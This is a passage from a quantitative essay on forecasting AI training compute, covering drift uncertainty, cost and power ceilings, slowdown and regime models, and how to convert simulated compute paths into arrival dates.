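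At that rate, better chips would supply 4.25 of the 10 OOM in the running example. The other 5.75 would have to come mainly from bigger budgets, and cost data cannot show whether budgets will grow more than 500,000-fold. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) takes a similarly limited approach to energy, forecasting costs with methods tested on more than 50 technologies. A compute forecast could use the same methods for chip prices and treat spending separately.

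The break around 2010 is a harsher test. A forecaster in 2010 who used 58 years of data, a drift of 0.18 OOM a year and a volatility of 0.2 would have predicted growth of 2.9 OOM by 2026, with a standard deviation of 1.2 OOM even with θ at 0.63. The compute used in the largest run actually grew by 10.2 OOM, six standard deviations more than predicted. Using the volatility of 0.71 measured since 2010 would have put the outcome inside the 95% range, but the 90% range would have been 14 OOM wide.

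Farmer and Lafond's cost data also contain breaks, which the fitted θ partly allows for and which they judged neither large nor common enough to prevent useful forecasts. The training compute record includes at least one break that was large enough to do so. The formula measures only how far the estimated average growth rate can be off when the underlying rate is constant, so it gives something close to a minimum for drift uncertainty.

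### Long-run forecasts in economics and finance

Economists and finance researchers have derived the same formula while studying different problems. In *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, Pástor and Stambaugh (2012) studied how risky stocks are for an investor who doesn't know their true expected return. They showed that in the simplest case, where returns are independent and their volatility is known, uncertainty about the average multiplies the variance by 1 + T/n. This factor is 1.24 for a 50-year forecast (T) based on 206 years of stock returns (n), and 2.56 for a 25-year compute forecast based on 16 years of data.

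Their full analysis allows expected returns to change over time and divides long-run variance into five parts. The first is the ordinary unpredictable variation in returns. The second, the tendency of good returns to follow bad ones, reduces the variance. The other three increase it: uncertainty about today's expected return, about future expected returns and about the model's parameters. Uncertainty about future expected returns contributed the most at long horizons. Variance per year was at least 1.3 times as high over 50 years as over one year, despite the strong tendency for returns to reverse.

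For training compute, a drift that changes over time is the equivalent of a changing expected return. Suppose that in the running example the drift changes by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 0.02 OOM, and has no tendency to return to its earlier value. After 25 years, it would typically be about 0.1 OOM a year above or below where it started. These changes alone would give total growth a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. The effect is this large because a change in the first year affects growth in all 25 years.

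A wandering drift also makes old data less useful for estimating the current drift. Even with a very long record, the standard error of that estimate would stay at about 0.06 OOM a year. This error, future changes in the drift and the yearly shocks together bring the 25-year standard deviation to 2.4 OOM. Farmer and Lafond pointed out that a changing drift can make squared errors grow faster than the square of the horizon, but they found no sign of this in technology costs over 20 years. The 0.02 figure is only an illustration, and 16 yearly changes are too few to estimate it.

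Outside knowledge about the drift can narrow a forecast. Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, required that investors never expect stocks to return less than safe assets. This restriction reversed Pástor and Stambaugh's result, making stocks less volatile over long horizons. A similarly mild restriction would barely narrow a compute forecast. If the estimated drift is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, ruling out negative drift has no practical effect, because zero is eight standard errors away. To narrow the forecast much, a restriction would have to exclude values within about 0.1 of the estimate.

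It is harder to estimate how long changes in the growth rate last than to estimate the average rate. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, calculated forecast ranges for US growth, inflation and other series over the next 10 to 75 years. They found that much of the uncertainty in 25-year forecasts came from not knowing how long changes in the growth rate would last. Their 90% range for average yearly growth in GDP per person narrowed from 0.3–3.7% over 10 years to 0.9–2.7% over 75. For population, whose growth rate moves in long swings, the range widened from 0.4–1.2% to 0–1.6%.

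Because few separate 25-year periods are available for testing, Müller and Watson checked their method on daily financial data, using about a year of observations to forecast the average over the next half year. When they assumed no persistence, their 90% ranges for stock returns contained the outcome 88% of the time. For interest rates, which are highly persistent, the same method did so only 24% of the time. Ranges designed to allow for many kinds of persistence contained the interest rate outcomes 85% of the time.

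These tests used a horizon half as long as the record. A 25-year compute forecast based on 16 years of data has a horizon more than one and a half times as long as its record, so even the better method's success is only partly reassuring.

Müller and Watson also give an example in which the range would have been too wide. Using US data from 1901 to 1946 and assuming no persistence, they calculated a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth over the next 46 years. Growth averaged 2.1%, and because the postwar economy was much steadier, a range based on its volatility would have been only 1.3% to 2.4%. Compute growth may also have become steadier. The measured volatility of the largest run was 0.86 OOM for the nine yearly changes up to 2019 and 0.52 for the seven since. With so few years, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a forecaster who pools the whole period may overestimate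 future volatility by including the early years of deep learning.

### Choosing a spread

The table below compares the main options for the running example. All have a median gain of 10 OOM and use the figure of 0.2, but they differ in their assumptions about the drift and how growth in one year relates to growth in others. The ranges don't include uncertainty about the volatility.

| Model | SD of 25-year gain (OOM) | 90% range (OOM) | 95th percentile ÷ median |
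|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years, known drift | 1.0 | 8.4–11.6 | 44 |
| Years correlated at 0.5, known drift | 1.7 | 7.2–12.8 | 590 |
| Independent years, drift from 16 years of data | 1.6 | 7.4–12.6 | 430 |
| Independent years, drift from 6 years of data | 2.3 | 6.3–13.7 | 5,500 |
| θ of 0.63, drift from 16 years of data | 2.2 | 6.4–13.6 | 3,700 |
| Years correlated at 0.5, drift from 16 years of data | 2.6 | 5.7–14.3 | 21,000 |
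| Independent years, drift judged 90% likely to be 0.2–0.6 | 3.2 | 4.7–15.3 | 180,000 |
| Single draw with a spread of 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.8–18.2 | 170 million |

The known-drift models are suitable for short horizons and for conditional questions, such as how much compute could vary if growth averaged 0.4 OOM a year in the long run. They understate the uncertainty in a 25-year forecast. A model with correlated years is appropriate if shocks come from causes that last several years, such as data center construction, but it still has to allow for drift error. In the rows with a correlation of 0.5, which use the autoregressive formula, including drift error raises the standard deviation from 1.7 to 2.6 OOM.

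The estimated-drift models suit a forecaster who expects the growth process of the past 16 or 6 years to continue and uses that period's average. For the largest run, the average is 0.64 OOM a year since 2010 and 0.55 since 2020. A forecaster who instead chooses 0.4 because spending can't keep rising at its recent pace is relying on judgment, and s/√n doesn't measure the error in a judgment. That forecaster should state a range for the drift directly. A 90% range of 0.2 to 0.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12 OOM a year. The standard deviation of total growth over 25 years is then 3.2 OOM if the yearly shocks are independent and 3.5 if they are correlated at 0.5 from one year to the next.

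A single-draw model draws one growth rate for each simulated path and keeps it for all 25 years, so a spread of 0.2 OOM a year becomes a spread of 5 OOM by the end. This is a mistake if 0.2 is the volatility of yearly growth, because the model treats growth in different years as perfectly correlated. Growth would never vary within a path, and 2.3% of paths would shrink every year. The record of the largest run is very different, even after allowing for estimation error, since its yearly growth has ranged from −0.90 to 2.06 OOM.

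The same model is defensible if 0.2 describes uncertainty about the 25-year average growth rate. A forecaster would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 if they thought there was an 80% chance that the average will fall between 0.18 OOM a year, the rate before 2010, and 0.70, the rate for the top five language models since 2020. Adding independent yearly shocks would then raise the standard deviation of total growth over the 25 years only from 5.0 to 5.1 OOM. Such a wide range is reasonable for someone who takes another change like the one around 2010 seriously, but they would have to justify it by explaining what could cause such a change, not by pointing to yearly volatility.

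A single-draw model can also match a narrower forecast at one date. With a spread of 0.064 OOM a year, its standard deviation after 25 years is 1.6 OOM, the same as in a model with independent shocks and a drift estimated from 16 years of data. But after five years its standard deviation is only 0.32 OOM, compared with 0.51 OOM in the model with shocks, so it would understate the chance that compute reaches a given level unusually early.

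To include both kinds of error, a simulation should draw the drift once for each path and then draw a new shock for every year. An easy mistake is to put the drift draw inside the yearly loop. The drift errors then cancel like ordinary shocks, and the forecast looks almost as narrow as if the drift were known. In the running example with a standard error of 0.05, this mistake gives a 25-year standard deviation of 1.03 OOM instead of 1.60.

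## Modelling ceilings, slowdowns and accelerations

Adding drift error widens a forecast, but each path still grows at one average rate for the whole horizon. Training budgets can't keep growing that way for long. If the largest run costs $1 billion and that cost multiplies by 3.5 every year, the largest run will cost $79 trillion after nine years. About five months later, it will cost as much as world output in 2026, which the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $126 trillion.

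Better inputs barely change the answer. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting energy and the part of the hardware's life that the run used up. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier* (2026), charts Epoch AI's cost estimates and reports a roughly tenfold rise since then, so about $400 million is a more realistic starting cost. The IMF expects world output to reach $158 trillion in 2031, which is growth of 4.6% a year, and the table below allows for that growth.

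| Starting cost | Cost growth (times a year) | Years until a run costs 1% of world output | Years until it costs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| $400 million | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| $400 million | 2.4 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The last row uses 2.4, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for 2016 to 2024. Even at that slower rate, the limit is reached well before year 25.

Electricity supply would limit growth at a similar date. Epoch AI estimates that the power used by frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.1 a year and would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. World electricity demand will then average about 3,000 gigawatts, and at the same growth rate a single run would need that much by about 2038.

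The running example has the same problem, although its drift is only 0.4 OOM a year. Over 25 years, higher spending would have to supply the 5.75 OOM that better chips wouldn't, raising the cost of a run from $400 million to about $225 trillion. That is nearly the whole world economy's annual output by then, which would be about $234 trillion at real growth of 2.5% a year. A drift of 0.4 for 25 years therefore already assumes that chips will improve faster than they do now, or that the economy will grow faster than it does now.

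### Where the growth comes from

A simple way to find the limits is to split the size of a run into three factors:

- training compute = spending on hardware × chip performance per dollar × length of the run

Epoch AI estimates that frontier language model training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which adds 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year to training compute. Chips add another 0.17 OOM. For compute to grow by 0.70 OOM a year, growth in hardware spending must supply the remaining 0.38 OOM, which means spending must grow 2.4 times a year.

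The estimated growth in training costs, 0.54 OOM a year, covers both hardware spending and run length, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. A forecaster who adds growth in run length to growth in training costs therefore counts run length twice.

Using chips more fully could also increase training compute, though Epoch AI found that utilisation grew only about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with data. A developer that now gets 40% of its chips' maximum speed could gain at most 0.4 OOM this way.

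**Run length** will probably stop growing first. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start allows a longer run but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run lasting D years is proportional to

- D × e^(−gD)

This is largest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40. The best length is then 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, runs would reach the economic limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

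Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year on the length of training runs, which they would reach around March 2029. It gives two 90% intervals for that date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036, and the wider one is safer for a long forecast. It estimates that once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow by a factor of 3.2 a year instead of 4.8. Over 25 years, the difference is 4.4 orders of magnitude.

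Run length may already have stopped growing. Epoch AI cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. Extending them to a year would add a one-time gain of 0.78 OOM. If run length instead kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, runs would last 750 years by the end of the forecast.

**Chip performance per dollar** can grow for longer, but nobody knows whether it can do so for 25 years. According to Epoch AI, theoretical analysis suggests that AI hardware can improve at least another 50-fold, or 1.7 OOM. At 0.17 OOM a year, that improvement would take ten years. A forecaster who holds the rate for 25 years assumes an 18,000-fold improvement. This may be possible, since the 50-fold figure is a lower bound, but it is a strong assumption to leave unstated.

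**Spending** has the most room to grow, with 3.5 OOM between $400 million and 1% of world output. Financing may run out sooner than this suggests, because a developer or its partners must buy a cluster long before they have used it up. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that a frontier training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if the trend continued. The post predicts that investors would probably refuse to fund the 2030 system unless AI had become far more capable by then.

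Developers can postpone the limit by shifting more of their existing compute to final training runs. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a company that gave up all its experiments could make its final runs ten times larger, a one-time gain of 1 OOM.

### Lead times

Growth can slow long before money or chips run out, because bigger projects take longer. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Edelman and Ho argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but will pay for perhaps a tenfold one, wait to see what it earns and then decide about the next. The wait includes the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, and the lead time depends on what the developer has to build.

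| What the developer needs | Spending on compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

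Their best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's compute was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times they put it around 2035. That delay cuts average growth in spending from 0.34 to about 0.18 OOM a year, without any hard ceiling.

Growth since then has been faster than their starting trend. OpenAI's compute spending is now tripling each year, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Edelman and Ho also noted exceptions, such as xAI building its Colossus data center in 122 days and developers being able to start on permits before funding arrives. They thought the added delay might be as little as four months for each tenfold increase. They also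 expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after total compute slowed, because developers could give training a larger share of it. Fast growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a later slowdown.

### A slowdown based on one company's plans

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a compute path that slows at a known date. They estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported by The Information, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. After 2030, they held growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

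They then estimated how the slowdown would affect the time horizon, a measure by the AI evaluation organization METR of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. Halving compute growth therefore halves growth in the time horizon. In this model, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

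Whitfill and colleagues called the scenario mainly illustrative. It covers one company's total R&D compute, not its largest run, and a company's spending plans can change within months. The assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress also rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers. Letting the number of human researchers also affect algorithmic progress made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

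The bigger limitation for a long forecast is that the path has only one slowdown date. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown in 2028 is plausible probably thinks one in 2032 is plausible too.

### A slowdown at a random date

The simplest way to include that uncertainty is to draw the date. If log growth is f before the slowdown and w afterward, and the slowdown comes after τ years, then

- gain after T years = wT + (f − w)τ
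- standard deviation of the gain = (f − w) × standard deviation of τ

Suppose compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year until a slowdown τ years from now, and then by 0.2 OOM a year until year 25. The total gain is 5 + 0.5τ OOM. If τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 14, the gain is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 12 OOM.

The slow rate of 0.2 OOM a year is roughly the pace that better chips would sustain if budgets grew only as fast as the world economy. *Slowdown After 2028* uses a lower rate of 0.15 OOM, or 1.4 times a year, compared with 3.55 times a year while funding was rising. At the lower rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth it projects for 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. A commenter on the post started instead from chip supply. If production grew 1.3 times a year and hardware improved 1.2 times, compute would grow 1.56 times, or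 0.19 OOM. The two estimates differ by 1.2 OOM over 25 years.

A variable that is equally likely to take any value in a range has a standard deviation equal to the width of the range divided by √12. For a range of 6 OOM, this is 1.7 OOM. In the running example, 25 years of random yearly shocks to growth give a standard deviation of 1.0 OOM, so uncertainty about a single date adds more to the spread of the forecast.

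The distribution also isn't lognormal, as a comparison with a normal distribution of log compute with the same center and standard deviation shows.

| Point in the distribution | Random slowdown (OOM) | Normal approximation (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Median | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Mean of compute | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 95th percentile | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| 99th percentile | 11.9 | 13.0 |

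The approximation is good for a 90% range, but its 99th percentile is 12 times too high and its mean is about 40 times too large. It also gives a 4% chance of exceeding 12 OOM, which no path in the model can do.

Adding independent yearly shocks of 0.2 OOM raises the variance from 3 to 4 and the standard deviation to 2.0. The 90% range becomes 5.8 to 12.2 OOM. The shocks also smooth the distribution's sharp edges, so the normal approximation then overstates the 99th percentile by only a factor of 3.

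At shorter horizons, the model's distribution of gains is lopsided. After five years, 75% of paths have not yet slowed, and all of these have gained exactly 3.5 OOM. The other 25% are spread between 2.0 and 3.5 OOM. A symmetric range around the median of 3.5 OOM would therefore include higher gains, which the model rules out.

An average path spends 17 years at the slow rate, so if the forecaster's uncertainty about that rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM a year, it adds as much variance as uncertainty about the date. The total standard deviation then rises to 2.5 OOM, even without yearly shocks.

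The later dates in the window also imply training runs that would be hard to pay for. If the cost of a run starts at $400 million and grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, it would exceed world output after 10.5 years, and 29% of the dates are later than that. Those paths require cheaper chips or a much larger economy. A forecaster who expects neither should end the window earlier. With dates between 2 and 10 years, the gain ranges from 6 to 10 OOM and its standard deviation falls to 1.2.

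### A ceiling approached gradually

Growth may instead fade as developers use up the remaining room. One way to model this is to let growth depend on the distance to a ceiling that itself rises by w each year:

- growth = w + k × (log of the ceiling − log of compute)

If D is the distance to the ceiling at the start, in OOM, then

- gain after T years = wT + D × (1 − e^(−kT))

Today's growth rate determines k. If growth is 0.7 OOM per year now and 0.2 in the long run, k × D must equal 0.5. A sudden slowdown after τ years uses up 0.5τ OOM of room, so the two models are easy to compare.

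| Room (OOM) | Equivalent date of a sudden slowdown (years) | 25-year gain, sudden (OOM) | 25-year gain, gradual (OOM) | Growth after 5 years, gradual (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 14 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 0.55 |

The models give similar long-run gains unless the ceiling is very high, but under a gradual slowdown growth starts to fall immediately. With 4 OOM of room below the ceiling, growth falls to 0.54 within three years, so we could begin to tell the models apart from data fairly soon. The largest run has grown more slowly since 2023, which fits a gradual slowdown, but the record is too short to be strong evidence.

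Raising spending on a training run from $400 million to 1% of world output leaves room for 3.5 OOM of growth. Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* discussed another one-time gain, from lower profit margins on chips. The post's author estimated that these margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them would add up to 0.4 OOM. The two gains total about 4 OOM, the middle row of the table.

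The ceiling should still vary between simulated paths, because even near-term limits are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated that the chips available for training in 2030 would support a run of between 10^29 and 5×10^30 FLOP, a range of 1.7 orders of magnitude.

A ceiling also reduces the effect of yearly shocks, as a slow return to a trend line does. If compute starts 4 OOM below the ceiling and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, the shocks contribute a standard deviation of about 0.4 OOM after 25 years, compared with 1.0 OOM without a ceiling.

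A logistic curve behaves differently when applied to compute than when applied to the logarithm of compute. When it is applied to compute, the growth rate is proportional to 1 − compute/ceiling, so compute at a tenth of the ceiling is still growing at 90% of its maximum rate. Nearly all the slowing happens within the last factor of ten below the ceiling, which looks like a sudden stop on a 25-year chart.

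### Switching between regimes

Neither model lets growth recover. A regime-switching model does, by giving each year a chance of moving between states with different growth rates:

- growth this year = average growth in the current regime + shock
- average length of a regime = 1 ÷ yearly chance of leaving it

Suppose compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year in a fast regime and 0.2 in a slow one. It starts in the fast regime, which has a 12.5% chance of ending each year, while the slow regime has a 5% chance. Fast periods then last 8 years on average and slow ones 20. The average gain over 25 years is 10.6 OOM, compared with 8.9 if the slow regime were permanent. Without yearly shocks, the standard deviation of the gain is 3.3 OOM, almost twice that of the random-slowdown example.

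Most of the extra spread comes from the constant yearly chance of a slowdown, not from recoveries. A constant chance makes very early and very late slowdowns much more likely than a window of 2 to 14 years does. There is a 4% chance that fast growth lasts all 25 years and compute rises by 17.5 orders of magnitude. A real budget would make a slowdown more likely as runs became more expensive, so the model should either increase the chance of a slowdown as compute grows or add a ceiling.

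Regimes also produce runs of fast years, so a forecaster who adds the autocorrelation estimated from past growth to a regime model may count the same booms twice. The shocks within each regime should include only the variation that the regimes don't explain.

### How AI could raise growth

All these limits assume an economy and a chip industry much like today's, and AI could change both. In an economic model that Epoch AI describes, a large enough training run can automate all work, and optimal AI investment quickly rises to double-digit percentages of world output. Edelman and Ho doubted a similar result, that the optimal investment today is $25 trillion, because investors don't know what such spending would return. But their objection weakens as AI revenue grows. If a single run could cost 20% of world output instead of 1%, spending could grow by another 1.3 OOM, which is about two and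 a half more years of growth at 3.5 times a year.

A faster-growing economy would raise the ceiling every year. If AI pushed economic growth to 30% a year, budgets could grow by 0.11 OOM a year without taking a larger share of output. If it also doubled the rate of improvement in chips, compute could grow by 0.46 OOM a year indefinitely, which is more than the running example's drift. Over 15 years, that would add 3.9 OOM to a path that would otherwise grow by 0.2 OOM a year. Sustaining the present rate of 0.7 OOM a year would need even faster economic growth or much cheaper chips.

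Epoch AI suggests that robots could also shorten construction times and AI systems could improve project designs, though it calls these possibilities very speculative. Shorter lead times would matter most after the early 2030s, when further growth may require new chip factories.

AI that automates AI research is the most discussed source of acceleration, but its effect on training compute is less direct. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. The main objection is that research needs large experiments, so a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration. The author thinks there is a good chance it wouldn't.

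If that is right, capabilities could advance quickly while training compute continues to grow slowly. Compute growth might later rise, as better AI earned more money or designed better chips, or fall, if developers found it cheaper to improve algorithms than to buy hardware. A forecaster should therefore treat faster research and faster compute growth as related but separate events, and not raise every compute path because AI research might speed up.

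### Crashes, bans and the two tails

Investors could lose confidence well before budgets reach any physical limit. The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) listed a reassessment of expectations about technology among the main risks to the world economy. The Associated Press's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that in October the fund warned of growing risks from debt, including the debt behind the AI boom.

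The lost time after a crash would usually matter more than the initial drop. If budgets fell by 80%, compute would drop by 0.7 OOM. But if the largest run then took five years to pass its old record, compute would miss the 3.5 OOM of growth that the earlier rate would have produced in that time. If growth then resumed at the old rate, compute would stay 3.5 OOM below its earlier trend permanently.

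Governments or developers could also slow training deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a general pause but proposed letting governments block risky training and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If such a wait delayed every tenfold increase in compute by 90 days, growth of 0.70 OOM a year would fall to 0.60, and the 25-year gain would be 2.6 OOM lower. A ban on larger runs would set growth to zero from a given date, and a fixed cap on compute would be a ceiling. A limit on capability is harder to model, because better algorithms would let developers reach it with less and less compute.

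None of these proposals is certain to become law, and a law might not last 25 years. A model can reasonably include policy as one of several possible causes of a break, with its own probability, date and length.

The table below shows how ceilings and breaks affect different parts of the distribution, using the random-slowdown example without yearly shocks as the baseline. The gain is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6 OOM after the crash or ban, and between 12 and 18 OOM after the acceleration. The 10% probabilities are illustrative.

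| Model | 5th percentile (OOM) | Median (OOM) | 95th percentile (OOM) | SD (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slowdown | 6.3 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| With a ceiling at 10 OOM | 6.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| With a 10% chance of a crash or ban | 3.0 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| With a 10% chance of acceleration | 6.3 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| With a 10% chance of each | 3.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 3.2 |

The ceiling removes the highest outcomes without changing the median. The possibility of a crash lowers the median by only a third of an order of magnitude, but it lowers the 5th percentile by 3.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,000. Acceleration similarly raises the high percentiles much more than the median.

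The outer percentiles are very sensitive to these probabilities. With no crash, raising the chance of acceleration from 5% to 10% raises the 95th percentile from 12 to 15 OOM. Forecasters can't determine from historical growth rates which probability is closer to the truth, so those who include such events should state the probability they assign to each.

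## Converting compute paths into dates

The ranges so far have been for compute at a fixed date. To forecast when compute will reach a fixed amount, a forecaster can record when each of the same simulated paths first reaches it. Statisticians call that time the first hitting time or first-passage time. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, reviewed first-hitting-time models for events such as equipment failures, hospital stays and strikes. In the strike model, the distance between management's position and labor's drifts toward zero, and the strike ends when it reaches zero. For training compute, the distance is the gap in OOM between today's largest run and the required amount.

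The distribution of arrival dates is more skewed than the distribution of log compute. Suppose one path grows by 0.6 OOM a year and another by 0.2, each 0.2 away from the running example's drift of 0.4. After 25 years they have gained 15 and 5 OOM, each 5 away from the median of 10. But the fast path gains its first 10 OOM in about 17 years, about 8 years before the median path, while the slow path takes 50 years, 25 years longer than the median. The waiting time is the OOM still needed divided by the growth rate, so it rises more and more steeply as growth approaches zero. A path with no growth never reaches the threshold, so it has no arrival date, even though its compute in year 25 is well defined.

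### The waiting time in a random walk

Suppose log compute follows a random walk with drift m and volatility s, and changes continuously instead of once a year. If the gap is d, the mean and variance of the waiting time T follow in five steps:

1. When compute reaches the required amount, it has gained exactly d. This gain is mT plus the sum of the shocks up to that time.
2. The shocks average zero, so mT must average d. The mean waiting time is d/m.
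3. Shocks add s² of variance for each year of waiting, so the variance of their sum is s² × d/m.
4. The sum of the shocks is also d − mT, so its variance is m² times the variance of T.
5. Setting the two expressions equal gives a variance for T of ds²/m³.

In the running example, the mean time to close a gap of 10 OOM is 10/0.4 = 25 years, and the variance is 10 × 0.04/0.4³ = 6.25, so the standard deviation is 2.5 years. Dividing the standard deviation of compute in year 25, which is 1 OOM, by the drift gives the same answer, and this shortcut works well when the range of dates is narrow. Slow growth makes dates much less certain because the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift. At 0.2 OOM a year, the mean doubles to 50 years and the standard deviation almost triples, to 7.1 years.

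The waiting time has an inverse Gaussian distribution, which has a longer tail on the late side. Its parameters are the mean, d/m, and a shape parameter, d²/s², in the notation of *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025), which applies it to patients' health. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, then

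- chance of arriving within t years = Φ((mt − d)/(s√t)) + e^(2md/s²) × Φ(−(mt + d)/(s√t))

The first term is the chance that compute is above the required amount in year t. The second is the chance that it reached that amount earlier but has since fallen back below it. In the running example, the terms are 50% and 2% at 25 years, so the median waiting time is slightly under 25 years. The second term matters more when growth is slow, and with zero drift it equals the first. In that case, counting only the paths above the requirement in year t would miss half of those that had reached it.

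A simulation with yearly steps gives a mean crossing time of about 25.6 years instead of 25, because it records each crossing at the end of the year. This error of about 0.6 years is negligible in a 25-year forecast but would matter in a three-year one.

### Uncertain growth rates and paths that never arrive

The table gives waiting times for a gap of 10 OOM under four of the earlier models.

| Model | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance of never arriving |
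|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years, known drift | 22 | 25 | 28 | 0 |
| Independent years, drift from 16 years of data | 21 | 25 | 31 | Negligible |
| Independent years, drift judged 90% likely to be 0.2–0.6 | 18 | 25 | 41 | 0.05% |
| Single draw with a spread of 0.2 | 15 | 25 | 70 | 2.3% |

All four models have a median of about 25 years, so reporting only the median date would hide nearly all the differences between them. The single-draw model, which keeps one growth rate for the whole path, has a 10th percentile 10 years before the median and a 90th percentile 45 years after it. In 2.3% of its paths the growth rate is zero or negative, so compute never reaches the target level.

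That model has no finite mean waiting time. Leaving out the paths that never arrive doesn't help, because enough of the remaining paths have growth just above zero, and waits of thousands of years, to make the average infinite. A simulation will always produce a mean, but that mean depends on how many paths the forecaster ran and where the simulation stopped.

If a path's drift is negative, yearly shocks rarely carry it to the threshold. Lee and Whitmore give the chance that a random walk ever reaches a threshold it is drifting away from as e^(−2d|m|/s²) in this notation. With a drift m of −0.01 OOM a year, a volatility s of 0.2 and a gap d of 10 OOM, that chance is 0.7%. With a drift of exactly zero, compute would eventually reach the threshold, but the mean wait would be infinite, as *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out.

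Slowdowns also spread out the later arrival dates. In the earlier random-slowdown example, the gain after 25 years is between 6 and 12 OOM, but the wait for 10 OOM is between 15 and 45 years, because each remaining OOM takes five years once growth has slowed to 0.2 OOM a year. If compute also had a fixed ceiling below the required amount, no path would ever reach that amount.

### When the required amount is uncertain

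If the estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of q OOM, and its error is independent of the path, the two sources of variance add:

- variance of compute relative to the requirement in year t = s²t + q²
- variance of the waiting time = ds²/m³ + q²/m²

*On competing risk and degradation processes* treats the unknown threshold as a random variable and shows, for one such case, that the time to reach it follows a mixture of inverse Gaussian distributions. Drawing a separate threshold for each simulated path produces the same kind of mixture.

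| SD of the required amount (OOM) | SD of the waiting time (years) | Share of variance from the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 90% |

Estimates of the compute required for advanced capabilities can have a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude (OOM), which makes the 90% range about 10 OOM wide. Modeling yearly volatility more carefully would then barely change the forecast dates. Uncertainty this large also makes early arrival far more likely. If compute must grow by exactly 10 OOM to meet the requirement, the chance of that happening within 15 years is less than one in a million, but a standard deviation of 3 OOM around that figure raises the chance to 10%.

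The forecaster should draw the threshold once for each path. If the simulation draws a new threshold every year, a single low draw is enough for a path to cross, and with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude the median date comes out about seven years too early. Redrawing the drift every year narrows the range but does not shift its center.

The requirement can also fall over time. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, which would lower the requirement by 0.48 OOM a year. If this continued, the running example's gap would close at 0.88 OOM a year and the mean wait would fall from 25 years to 11. But a forecaster would also have to include uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress, and an error in that rate would repeat every year, as a drift error does.

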